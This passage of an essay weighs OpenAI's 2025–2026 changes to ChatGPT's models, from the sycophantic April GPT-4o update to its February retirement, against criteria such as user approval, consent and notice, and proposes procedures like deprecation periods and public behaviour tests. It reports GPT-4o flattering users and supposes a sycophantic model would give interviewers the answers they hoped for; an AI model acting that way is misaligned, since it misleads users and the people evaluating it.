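People in the dispute appealed to five criteria, which the table applies to the six main changes. "Published principles" are OpenAI's own. "Measured outcomes" are effects on users' lives, so better answers in a test aren't enough. "Consent" means the people affected agreed beforehand.

| Change | User approval | Expert judgement | Published principles | Measured outcomes | Consent |
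|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April update | For in A/B tests; complaints after release | Some testers uneasy | Against | Unknown | No |
| Its rollback | Probably for; no figures | For | For, though the restored version still flattered | Unknown | No |
| August replacement | Divided | For on flattery and crises; unclear on warmth | For on candour; unclear on warmth | Unknown; answers better in tests | No |
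| Restoration of GPT-4o | For among those who asked; otherwise unknown | Divided | For on choice; against on sycophancy | Unknown | Yes, for subscribers who chose it |
| September routing | Against among campaigners; otherwise unknown | For in a crisis; unknown for ordinary sadness | For on safety; against on openness | Unknown | No; it overrode a choice |
| February retirement | Unknown; few chose GPT-4o, and most couldn't | Unknown | No clear rule | Unknown | No, but 15 days' notice |

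The August entries cover warmth because OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style as warm and empathetic, so a colder model could break the company's principles, as a flattering one could. The September entry on openness reflects another commitment in the Spec, to be more transparent when OpenAI changes a model's behaviour significantly. The October 2025 edition contains that commitment, and ChatGPT was still switching models without announcing it at that time.

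No change passes on every count, and the column that most people would call decisive is the emptiest. Each criterion also leads somewhere its own supporters wouldn't want to go:

- User approval, as OpenAI measured it, favoured the April update. The users who mocked that update would hardly accept the verdict.
- Expert judgement supports moving a distressed user to a safer model. But doctors normally need a patient's informed consent to treatment, and few of them would defend changing it without telling her.
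- OpenAI could have made the April update comply with its published principles by deleting the rule against sycophancy. Anyone who values the Model Spec as a check on the company would be appalled.
- Zhao and colleagues found that daily users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants. If measured loneliness settled the matter, OpenAI should have retired ChatGPT along with GPT-4o.
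- Nobody agreed to the April rollback, and some people presumably liked the flattering version. A strict rule of consent would have obliged OpenAI to leave it running for them.

None of these criteria is enough on its own, but failing any of them is a reason to demand an explanation. The rollback failed on consent, but OpenAI had a good explanation, since the update was doing harm and an earlier version was ready. The September routing failed on both consent and openness. Danger to the user can explain why OpenAI switched the model, but not why it didn't label the switch.

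### Which procedures would help?

After the August backlash, Platformer proposed that AI companies never cut off a model without warning unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. It said users should get at least several months' notice, and that companies should offer transparency where they can't offer users control. Software engineers already work in a similar way. Wu cites research recommending that a provider first mark a feature as deprecated, tell developers what to use instead, and only later remove it. OpenAI does this for paying developers. On 3 June 2026, it told them that Agent Builder, one of its development tools, would shut down on 30 November. That gave them 180 days' notice, while ChatGPT subscribers had 15 days to prepare for the loss of GPT-4o.

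Platformer's exception is too narrow, because the April update was harmful but not catastrophic, and OpenAI was right to withdraw it at once. Serious harm would be a better threshold, as long as OpenAI explained its decision within days.

People can grieve for a retired model even when they have advance notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would retire three Claude 3 models, and closed access two months later. About 200 people then held a funeral for Claude 3, including a resurrection ritual, in a San Francisco warehouse. They had had time to plan it, whereas ChatGPT's users found out that GPT-4o was gone when they opened the app. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, since far more people used GPT-4o.

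Legacy access is useful for the same reason. Willison, passing on someone else's point, wrote that ChatGPT should be more careful with advice about people's lives, but that anyone already relying on it would feel a sudden loss if it disappeared without warning. A few months with both models gives such a person time to adjust. Daring Fireball reasonably argues that paying customers can expect advance notice, but not permanent access to an old model. While the old model remains available, the company should be free to fix dangerous behaviour in it, as long as it tells people what it has changed.

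Public tests of behaviour would help people check whether a model follows its stated rules. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the April failure, complained that OpenAI tests only for particular faults, and asked for a test of everything in the Model Spec. The tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 come fairly close. They try to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples, so a model that handles the bad haiku properly might still flatter someone about her marriage. They also take the Model Spec as given, so they can't show whether OpenAI's rules are any good.

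*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed some passages where they didn't. A survey like this has an advantage over user ratings and petitions because it reaches people who never join online campaigns, including those who don't use ChatGPT but are affected by other people's use of it. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. The survey also dealt with general rules and did not ask whether to withdraw GPT-4o. A stronger version would ask a random sample of people about the actual trade-off before a major change, and would commit OpenAI to publishing the result even if it went ahead regardless.

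In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it can reverse a retirement that turns out to be a mistake. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. The interviews seem less useful for a dispute like this one, because a model as sycophantic as GPT-4o might well give whatever answers its interviewer hoped to hear.

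### The duty to give notice and reasons

OpenAI may have the right to decide on a change and still owe people a warning and an explanation. A bus company can cut a route that loses money, but it should tell passengers beforehand. The right to decide depends on such things as who has the relevant knowledge and who pays for the service. The duty to warn exists because people rely on the service and OpenAI encouraged them to do so, and it holds even if the new model is better in every way. Many protesters who demanded accountability were asking for a warning and an explanation, which OpenAI could have given in August without bringing back GPT-4o.

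A company's statements about its plans add to the duty. A Chinese-language press release from the campaign, issued in the name of #keep4o 社群, alleges that Altman said on a livestream on 29 October 2025 that OpenAI had no plans to "sunset" GPT-4o. It also alleges that he answered "yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. Having no plans to retire a model isn't a promise to keep it, but an unqualified "yes" comes close to a promise. If the campaign's account is accurate, some subscribers probably kept paying because of what Altman said. OpenAI announced the retirement three months later, on 29 January 2026.

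Reasons should also be specific enough for people to dispute. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it gave a usage figure, which outsiders examined, but it gave nothing comparable to support its claim that newer models met users' needs.

When a developer changes a model's values, it should explain which aim now takes priority over which, what its tests found, and who is likely to be worse off. A month before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI might have written to its users: "GPT-5 will agree with you less often than GPT-4o. Our tests suggest it gives safer answers, but some of you will find it colder, and we don't yet know how it affects people who talk to ChatGPT every day. You can keep using GPT-4o until November." Many people would have objected, and they would rightly have been arguing about the trade-off itself.
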